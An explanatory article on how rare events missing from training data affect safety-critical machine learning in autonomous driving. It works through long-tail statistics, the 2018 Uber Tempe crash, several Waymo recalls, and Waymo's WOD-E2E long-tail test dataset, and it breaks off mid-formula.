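# Rare Events Missing from Training Data in Safety-Critical Machine Learning, and the Use of Transfer Learning and Ensembles in Autonomous Driving

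## What is training-set coverage, and in what ways can it fail?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. Coverage describes which of the conditions a system will meet in use appear in its training set, and how often. Recordings of ordinary operation contain many examples of common conditions and hardly any of rare ones. This shortage matters much more in a car than in software that recommends films, because rare conditions on the road are often the dangerous ones.

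A rare event is a condition so infrequent in normal operation that ordinary data collection records few or no examples of it. Each kind of rare event is improbable, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet regularly encounters one of them. Engineers call these events collectively the long tail.

Medicine has the same problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that surgical robots often learn from elementary suturing by well-trained surgeons, which may not be representative of a real operation. Aviation has the problem too. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a European Union Aviation Safety Agency report on how to assure the design of neural networks in safety-critical use.

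Developers of autonomous cars have tried to fill these gaps with transfer learning and to detect them with ensembles. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned from one dataset or task to learn another, so a project with too few examples can draw on someone else's. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, and a wide spread among those outputs can indicate that the training data gave little guidance.

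### Learning from labelled examples

Take a network that has to decide how hard a car should brake. Its input, x, is a camera image together with the car's speed. The label, y, is the braking that a human driver applied at that moment, in metres per second squared. The network computes its own answer, h(x), and a loss function L measures how far this answer lies from the label, for instance by squaring the difference. What the developers would like to make small is the risk, meaning the expected loss over everything the car will meet, with each situation weighted by its probability:

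$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows the probabilities. Training therefore minimises a substitute, the average loss over the m examples in the training set, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Averaging the loss over all frames gives rare events little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has a million frames, and that ten of them show a pedestrian crossing a motorway at night while the human driver brakes at 8 m/s². A network that does not brake in those ten frames has a squared-error loss of 64 on each, which adds 0.00064 to the average. An error of 0.1 m/s² on all the other frames, which a passenger would hardly notice, adds about 0.01, roughly sixteen times as much. Removing these small errors would therefore lower the average loss far more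 than learning to brake for the pedestrian.

The squared difference also ignores the consequences of an error. If a car brakes by 8 m/s² less than it should, the loss is 64 whether a person or a cardboard box is in front of it. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue more generally that such loss functions measure abstract distances between numbers, whereas a measure of human harm would also have to depend on the situation.

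Using the recorded average in place of the true risk assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution as the cases the system will meet in use (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). If they are, the average for any given network approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. Developers check the result on a test set, a portion of the examples kept out of training, but the test set normally comes from the same recordings. If the recordings contain no pedestrians on motorways at night, neither does the test set, so failing to handle such cases does not lower the network's score. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a separate term, operational error, for the error rate in open-world use, which can be higher than the error rate on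 the test set.

### What a driving system learns

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception finds and classifies objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Any of these modules may contain learned components. For the pedestrian on the motorway, perception has to recognise a dark upright shape as a person, prediction has to expect that the person will keep walking into the lane, and planning has to choose hard braking on a road where hard braking is normally a mistake. A gap in the training data can cause an error at any of these steps, and the error then affects the modules that follow.

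*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end if developers optimise the mapping from driving inputs to a driving action or motion plan as one learned system, whether or not it keeps recognisable intermediate stages. The modern reference point is PilotNet, a network that learned from human demonstrations to steer from camera images. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose overview is sympathetic to the end-to-end approach, Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to a single network, from cameras to actuation, with version 12 in 2024.

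Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design somewhere between the two. As Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system, one learned component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, another interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users and generate trajectories. A separate layer then checks each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours fewer and larger models but rejects a single opaque network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software warns that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo is criticising its competitors here, so its claims should be read with some caution. For coverage, the choice of architecture is secondary because all of these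 designs contain functions fitted to recorded data, though it does affect where a gap causes harm and how easily engineers can trace it.

A policy is the learned function that turns what the vehicle senses into a planned path or control command. Imitation learning trains a policy by supervised learning on records of human driving, and the braking network above is a small example. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning as the other prominent method. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence of imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning on unusual cases.

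They say imitation alone is not enough because examples of rare situations are sparse or absent, and drivers may respond to them inconsistently. In the invented training set above, the driver brakes in all ten frames with a pedestrian on the motorway. Real drivers might brake, swerve or fail to react in time, and the network would have to fit all of these responses. A policy's own actions also determine which situations it encounters next, so small errors can compound.

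Developers limit the problem by limiting where the car may drive. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is permitted to run. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the definition from SAE International, the engineering society, and mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, had such a domain in 2018. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber restricted testing to 45 mph and kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but set no limit on lighting. The domain therefore included pedestrians crossing wide city roads at night, though not those crossing motorways, and in March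 2018 a test car struck and killed a pedestrian on such a city road. An operating domain defines the conditions that the data ought to cover, but developers still need data from those conditions.

### Three ways for coverage to fail

Varshney and Alemzadeh adapted a definition of safety from general safety engineering to fit any application of machine learning. An outcome counts as a harm only if the loss to people exceeds some threshold, so a misfiled email is not a safety issue. Safety means reducing both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it. Risk assumes that the distribution of outcomes is known, so the expected loss can be calculated even though the next outcome is unknown. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the distribution itself is wholly or partly unknown, for lack of knowledge that could in principle be obtained. Some decision theorists object that a probability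 can express any uncertainty, which would make the separate category of epistemic uncertainty redundant. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge the objection but keep the distinction. This seems right for engineering purposes, since training minimises an estimate of risk and contains no term for epistemic uncertainty.

Crashes involving pedestrians crossing expressways are rare but often fatal. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, counts only 4,170 of them in the United States over about five years, but 56.7% were fatal. Crashes with a turning vehicle were far more common, and 1.1% of them were fatal. In 2024, 1,162 pedestrians died on interstates, freeways and expressways, including stranded motorists, road workers and tow-truck drivers who were not trying to cross. More than 80% of these deaths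 happened in the dark. *Pedestrians*, NHTSA's fact sheet for that year, puts the share of pedestrian deaths in the dark on all roads at 76%.

These are counts of crashes, so they don't include the times somebody walks across a motorway at night and reaches the other side. Jackson and colleagues note that no good national figures exist even for the distance that pedestrians walk. We therefore know fairly well how severe the event is, but not how likely a vehicle is to encounter it.

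**Samples from a different distribution.** Distribution shift means that situations have different probabilities in the training data than in use. For example, a company might record many miles on the right motorways, but only with test drivers who work office hours, when the car will later drive at night. If the developers know how the two distributions differ, they can partly correct for it by giving the few dusk and night recordings more weight in the average. This correction fails for situations that were never recorded. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that developers may be unable to find out what distribution their samples came from, in which case the standard corrections are unavailable.

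**Empty regions in the right distribution.** If the company records at all hours, in exactly the proportions in which its cars will later drive, the shift disappears. The night-time pedestrian may still be missing, because the event is so improbable that a sample of this size happens to contain none. Many different functions fit the recorded frames equally well but disagree about the missing frame. The method's built-in assumptions (its inductive bias), such as the form of the network and a preference for smooth functions, determine which of them training produces. One network might treat the dark shape as a roadside post and another as a shadow, with neither answer based on evidence about pedestrians on motorways.

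Varshney and Alemzadeh describe IBM's attempt to predict which employees would resign. If the records contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without promotion, and no one similar, a prediction for such a person rests almost entirely on assumption. They also warn against trusting a classifier's confidence where training data is this sparse. Confidence usually grows with distance from the boundary between two classes, but the boundary is arbitrary where there are no examples. Their remedy for the unusual employee was to have a person review the case. A car has only milliseconds to respond, too little time for human review, which leaves only something like a dead man's switch, a mechanism that stops the operation in a reasonable manner.

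The Tempe car is a loose example of assumptions determining a prediction, since its assumptions were part of the system's design. Its software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Until just over a second before impact, it predicted either that she would stay where she was or, when it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, that she would move along the lane beside the car.

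In principle, this second kind of ignorance can be remedied. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), a case study on detecting emergency vehicles, treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training set does not fully cover the input domain, and recommends studying the domain and refining the set. In practice, developers first have to know which of the two failures they have. A million night-time frames might contain no pedestrians because the test drivers avoided the stretches where people cross, or because crossings are rare everywhere. Developers cannot tell which from the dataset alone, and the remedies differ. If the drivers avoided those stretches, developers need to collect data there; if crossings are rare everywhere, they need to drive much more or obtain examples some other way.

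**Few cases in use.** The last failure can occur even with a perfect training set, so strictly speaking the gap is in the cases the system meets after training. Statistical theory justifies training through averages over many cases, but a deployed system meets only a small number of cases of a rare event. Suppose the best possible network has a true failure rate of 1% for pedestrians crossing a motorway at night, and a fleet meets twenty such crossings. The expected number of failures is 0.2, but the actual number must be a whole number, with a probability of about 82% of no failures and about 18% of at least one. A single failure would put the observed rate at 5%, five times the true rate.

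A web advertiser's prediction errors average out over billions of clicks, but an error by a self-driving car can harm a person crossing the road, and correct predictions at other crossings do not offset that harm. Once the network is as good as it can be, more training data cannot change this. The remaining options are to have the cars encounter fewer such crossings or to add protection that does not depend on the network's output.

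## What happens on the road when a car meets a rare condition?

Most public evidence about such failures comes from crash investigations and recall filings. In a robotaxi recall, the operator, which owns the vehicles, reports a defect to the regulator NHTSA and then changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive. The cars are seldom taken off the road. Waymo filed at least five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The NTSB's investigation of the 2018 crash in Tempe explains how the software worked in more detail than any of these filings.

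A driving system can fail in three ways when it meets a rare condition. It may not recognise the condition, for instance if it classifies a coned-off lane as open. It may recognise the condition but respond wrongly, for instance by slowing down when it should stop. Or it may have the right response available but give it too little weight against another hazard or goal. More recordings of coned-off lanes would help a network that cannot recognise them, but would do little for a planner whose engineers set too low a penalty for entering them. If the planner learned its priorities from human driving, however, missing examples could also have caused the wrong weighting.

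### Tempe, 2018

The woman killed by Uber's test car was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. That was enough time to stop, because a car braking at 8 m/s² from Uber's 45 mph limit stops in about 2.5 seconds and 25 metres.

The software spent most of those seconds switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the class changed, it did not use her earlier positions to forecast her path, so it failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, given how the software treated pedestrians away from crosswalks.

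About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software computed that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, to avoid needless emergency stops after false alarms. Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving. The failure at this point was in the design rather than in recognition, because the designers had given a real hazard too little weight against the nuisance of false alarms.

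The NTSB named the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause, not any of these failures. She was looking at her phone instead of the road. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. More night-time images of people with bicycles might have corrected the classification but would not have removed the one-second delay.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo reported that its cars had stopped or begun to stop for such buses and then moved off too early. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. It could compute that a yielding car was obstructing the bus, and the car would then drive on to clear the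 way.

That feature had already been present without causing this behaviour. The fault began with a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The company linked twelve citations to the fault, but no collisions. Its fix, which reached the whole fleet by November 17, stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped.

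So the system recognised the bus but gave it too little weight because of a faulty prediction. A long-standing lack of school buses in the training data does not easily explain this, since the behaviour appeared only with the new release. A gap in Waymo's pre-release tests seems at least as likely.

The correction may also have been incomplete. According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. An NHTSA information request covers cars that pass a bus while it is preparing to load, loading, or finishing, or at any time when its stop arm is out. The later violations could have a different cause from the earlier ones, because never stopping for a bus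 is a different fault from stopping and leaving too soon.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The incident happened in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable "and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

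The software therefore recognised at least the possibility of the condition but responded wrongly. The reason is less clear, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, which would make recognition partly at fault. Or the planner may have weighed the risk of driving through the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, which would fit with Waymo describing the defect only for higher-speed roads.

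On the day of the incident, Waymo barred its cars from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent fix. Those restrictions were probably too narrow. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

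### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 in Phoenix, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place.

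On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second error might, for example, lead a car closing in on slow traffic to move into a lane that is empty only because a work crew has closed it.

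Waymo again kept its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, which reduces the danger even if recognition remains uncertain. According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, so the first trips may have been few.

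Despite the remedy, there were eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, gives the dates of two of them. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone, which CBS News places on US 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder while trying to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, in which police deliberately slow all the lanes.

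*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo narrowed the system's operating conditions on November 6, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work area on November 9. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and service. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents happened despite corrective action after the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

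On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles for each. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, but that report probably repeated the figure from NHTSA's filing on the June recall.

According to Tiền Phong, the eight earlier incidents happened because the cars did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. In April, the cars had failed to recognise signs at ramps. Closures take many forms, each uncommon, and software that has learned to handle one may still fail on another. A long-tail problem would look like this from outside, but a poor correction in June would have left much the same record. For the traffic break, it isn't publicly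 known whether the software failed to recognise a police operation or recognised it but prioritised continuing to drive.

### An officer hidden by traffic

The recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on May 8, 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing, which says that an officer waved a robotaxi to a stop and cross traffic then hid him. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo explained that the system did not fully retain the officer's command while he was out of view. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause and finished updating the software on November 6.

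The car recognised the signal and at first obeyed it, so its mistake came afterwards. Training on more images of police officers' hand signals would not obviously help, because a system that plans only from what its sensors currently detect could make the same mistake however many images it was trained on.

Waymo's original report of what is probably the same crash gives a different impression. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it with the day removed. At an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic, the car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear, and drove in while an officer was directing another car through. Both vehicles needed towing, and Waymo reported no injuries. The narrative contains nothing about a hidden officer or a stop signal that the car had already obeyed. Anyone with only this account would reasonably have guessed that the software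 could not read hand signals.

### Inferring a gap in the data

Waymo's filings on the school buses, the flooded roads and the June freeway recall do not describe its training data. Public filings normally cover the vehicle's behaviour and how it was corrected. Commentators who attribute such an incident to missing training examples are usually inferring this from what the car did.

Other explanations often fit just as well. The construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if no network recognised a closure sign. Part of Waymo's remedy was a better way to identify planned zones. The information may have been missing from the map rather than the training set, or from both.

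To show that a gap in the training data caused a failure, an investigator would need to know how many comparable scenes the training set contained and what the perception software detected at the time. The best test would be to retrain the same network with added examples, changing nothing else, and replay the incident. If the failure disappeared both in the replay and on similar scenes the network had not seen, missing examples would be a strong explanation. Waymo can run this test, but outsiders generally can't, and they can't learn from a statement that new software "improves recognition" whether the engineers added data, changed the network or wrote a rule.

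On the public evidence, a coverage gap is most plausible for the closed lanes, where recognition failed repeatedly and in several ways. It is least plausible for the school buses, where the fault appeared with a new release. The flood and the hidden officer are in between.

### Safer on average

These failures occurred in a fleet that seems to crash much less than human drivers do. The press reports take their comparisons with humans from Waymo. The company calculates that its cars were 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles, which matches the 92% reduction Engadget quotes from its safety page. Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and Rivers cites a later claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

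The Los Angeles Times analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* is independent of the company but more limited. Using federal data, the newspaper found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. A falling rate does not by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's advantage is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes Waymo chose for the comparison.

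Like the average loss in training, a crash rate gives rare conditions little weight, so it can hide a serious weakness. If a share p of all miles falls in some rare condition, the overall crash rate is

$$\bar r = (1-p)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,r_{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in a thousand passes a closed lane. Human drivers crash once per million miles in ordinary conditions and five times per million miles beside closed lanes, for an overall rate of 1.004 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi crashes 0.08 times per million miles in ordinary conditions but 100 times per million miles beside closed lanes, twenty times as often as people do. Its overall rate is still about 0.18, 82% below the human rate.

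The real closed-lane incidents hardly affect the average crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions in any of the eleven cases before the November recall, and a crash rate doesn't count a car that drives through a work area without hitting anyone. The DMV based its ban on the hazard to construction workers, which exists before anyone is hurt. The average is also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo's general freeway service was only a few months old and most of its 170 million miles presumably came from surface streets.

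The failures recur because the cars run the same software. Human drivers who pass a confusing row of cones make different mistakes, and most make none. If one robotaxi misreads the cones, the next is likely to misread them too, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did on a single day. A company can correct the software in thousands of cars within days, but a faulty correction also reaches all of them.

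Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or nearly three million in the forty days from October 1 to November 9. Eleven incidents in that time amount to about one per 260,000 trips, but most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. The relevant rate for road workers is incursions per closed lane encountered, and the number of closed lanes the cars encountered is not public.

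## How much driving does it take to record rare events?

A developer who wants recordings of a rare event has to keep driving until one happens. Suppose the event occurs on average p times per mile, where p is very small. The chance that a given mile passes without it is about 1 − p. If the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without recording a single example is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

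For an event that happens once in 10 million miles, p is one ten-millionth. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will encounter the event once on average, but it has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of recording nothing. That chance falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. The fleet therefore needs to drive about 3/p miles, or 30 million miles in this case, for a 95% chance of recording at least one example.

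One example is seldom enough, because neural networks learn little from a single recording. If events occur independently at an average rate of p per mile, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% chance of recording at least ten of them in about 15.7/p miles. For an event that occurs on average once every 10 million miles, that distance is about 157 million miles.

Miles driven on real roads are not independent, because events such as floods and roadworks come in clusters. Fifty cars that pass the same flooded underpass in one evening record one flood fifty times. The formula therefore somewhat overstates how varied the examples will be. Developers can reduce the mileage needed to record an event, but only if they know where it tends to happen. If pedestrians cross one stretch of motorway fifty times as often as they cross motorways in general, cars that drive only there need 600,000 miles instead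 of 30 million.

### Ten thousand kinds of event

In a hypothetical long tail of 10,000 kinds of event, each kind occurs on average once in 10 million miles, so a rare event of some kind occurs about every 1,000 miles. After n miles, the expected number of kinds still unseen is 10,000 × e^(−pn), where p is the rate of each kind per mile (1 in 10 million). Multiplying that number by p gives the rate at which new kinds appear per mile.

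After 10 million miles the fleet has encountered about 10,000 rare events, but many were repeats. About 3,700 kinds (37%) remain unseen, and a new one appears about every 2,700 miles. After 20 million miles about 1,350 kinds remain unseen, and a new one appears about every 7,400 miles. The second 10 million miles cost as much in cars, drivers and fuel as the first, but added only about 2,300 new kinds, compared with about 6,300. The fleet would have to drive about 92 million miles before the expected number of unseen kinds fell to one.

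Equal rates make even this example optimistic. If kind i has its own rate pᵢ, new kinds appear at a rate of

$$\sum_i p_i\, e^{-p_i n}$$

per mile. The frequent kinds drop out of this sum quickly and leave the infrequent ones, which drop out very slowly. Suppose that half of the rare events belong to 500 kinds that each occur once in a million miles, and the other half to 500,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion. A rare event still happens every 1,000 miles, as before, but the search for new kinds goes quite differently.

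| Miles driven | Miles between new kinds, equal rates | Miles between new kinds, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100 | 1,460 |
| 10 million | 2,700 | 2,020 |
| 20 million | 7,400 | 2,040 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 2,210 |

With unequal rates, early progress is faster because the 500 frequent kinds of event appear almost at once, but progress then nearly stops. Driving n miles records most of the kinds with rates well above 1/n per mile and few of those with rates well below it. If the real rates span many orders of magnitude, more driving will always leave another group of rarer kinds unrecorded.

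Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, imagines two cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, so each kind appears about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, and only 1% of them appear in the same distance. After the engineers fix those, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

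Both cars meet surprises at the same overall rate at the start, so a developer cannot use that rate to tell which car they have. Repeats in the log are a better clue, and statisticians can use them to estimate what is still missing. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", which seems fair, since nobody has published the rates.

It isn't obvious what should count as one kind of rare event. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that a situation may be unfamiliar only because it combines familiar things in a new way. Stop signs, poles and pedestrians are all common. If a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Just 200 ordinary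 features can form about 1.3 million different groups of three. Most of those groups don't affect how a car should drive, but developers don't know in advance which ones do.

Koopman also claims that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an autonomous car means by definition that the car had too little training on something it encountered. This goes too far. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking, for example, was a design decision.

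### Miles that demonstrate safety

The best-known figures for how far autonomous cars must drive are about something else. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many miles would demonstrate that a car is safe. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet drives n miles with no deaths at all, the confidence C that its true rate is no higher than some benchmark follows from

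$$C = 1 - R^n$$

where R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death at the benchmark rate. This is the same calculation as before, with a death in place of a rare event. For 95% confidence it gives 3/p again, which is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

That distance is the minimum, because it assumes the fleet has no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles, for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less severe outcomes are more frequent, so they need much less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without a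 reported injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes a New York Times piece in which Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's record after roughly 100 million miles to an early trial result so good that researchers stop the study. The comparison is reasonable for injuries, but the distance was too short to support it for deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and about an 11% chance of driving 200 million, the distance Waymo passed in 2026.

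The number of miles needed for training differs from the number needed to demonstrate safety. A demonstration measures the total rate of one outcome, whatever caused it, while training needs examples of each cause. A fleet could drive 275 million miles without a death, either by handling unfamiliar events well enough or by luck, and still not have recorded most kinds of rare event. Conversely, a company could have recordings of every known hazard without having demonstrated anything about the safety of the car trained on them.

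Miles driven to record rare events also stay useful longer than miles driven to demonstrate safety. A human driver can record a flooded road, and the recording remains useful after a software update, provided the new cars have similar sensors. Demonstration miles count only if the system itself drove them, and strictly speaking only for the version that did. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came with a new release, after earlier releases had driven many millions of miles.

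### Searching the recordings

Fleets record far more driving than engineers can label, and almost all of it is uneventful. Developers therefore search the recordings for rare scenes and give those scenes a larger share of the training or test set, a practice known as data mining. Mining reduces the labelling and computation needed but not the driving, because a search can only find events that a car has already recorded.

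The most detailed public account is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments for testing end-to-end systems on long-tail scenes. Each segment lasts 20 seconds and includes images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would come to about 22 hours.

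They tested their search on a recent set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Automatic rules and a multimodal language model selected 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

The rules sort scenes into eleven categories:

- **Construction:** closures that change the route, people in uniform directing traffic, road surfaces damaged by the works.
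- **Intersections:** turns with poor visibility, complicated stop-sign encounters, other drivers breaking the law, cable cars.
- **Pedestrians:** people who are hard to see or who behave unexpectedly.
- **Cyclists:** riders losing control, groups of riders.
- **Cut-ins:** vehicles crossing the car's path or pushing into its lane.
- **Foreign object debris:** animals, boxes, glass and metal, but also flooded roads and roadside fires.
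- **Special vehicles:** emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over.
- **Multi-lane manoeuvres:** merging on freeways, passing blocked vehicles.
- **Single-lane manoeuvres:** overtaking on narrow roads, passing open car doors.
- **Spotlight:** scenes with particular unusual objects, which the team found by searching with Google's Gemini model.
- **Others:** whatever fits none of these.

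This list includes closures, people directing traffic and flooded roads, which were all among the situations behind Waymo's 2026 recalls. Waymo's engineers had evidently thought of these hazards by 2025, so it is unlikely that the failures happened because nobody there had considered them. The list does not show how many such scenes the company's driving software had trained on.

The 0.03% figure covers all the categories together, so floods alone must be far rarer. It also includes only scenes that this search found and the reviewers accepted. The reviewers looked at the 6,888 selected miles, which shows how many of the search's hits were wrong, but nobody reports checking a sample of the other 6.38 million miles for rare scenes the search missed. An event that happens once in 10 million miles also had a 53% chance of not occurring in those logs.

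To support their claim that the scenes are unusual, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several public datasets from 0 to 100. Their dataset scored clearly highest, with an average of around 93 for its rarest tenth. However, these scores are a language model's judgments rather than measured frequencies, and Gemini had helped to select some of the scenes.

### Scoring a rare scene

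Most tests of this kind are open-loop, meaning they compare a model's predicted path with a recording. In closed-loop tests, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect what happens next. The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted path and the path the recorded car took. This measure works badly when several responses are sensible. A model that predicts a swerve to the left around a falling scooter scores poorly if the recorded car went right.

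Xu and colleagues therefore had people judge alternative paths. In each segment, labellers picked the moment at which the hazard was visible and the car had begun to respond. An existing model generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and the labellers chose three from a shortlist to rate. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Labellers could deduct more where faults combined.

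A model's own path then earns a score according to how close it comes to a rated one. If the rating is s, the score is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)-1,\ 0\right)}$$

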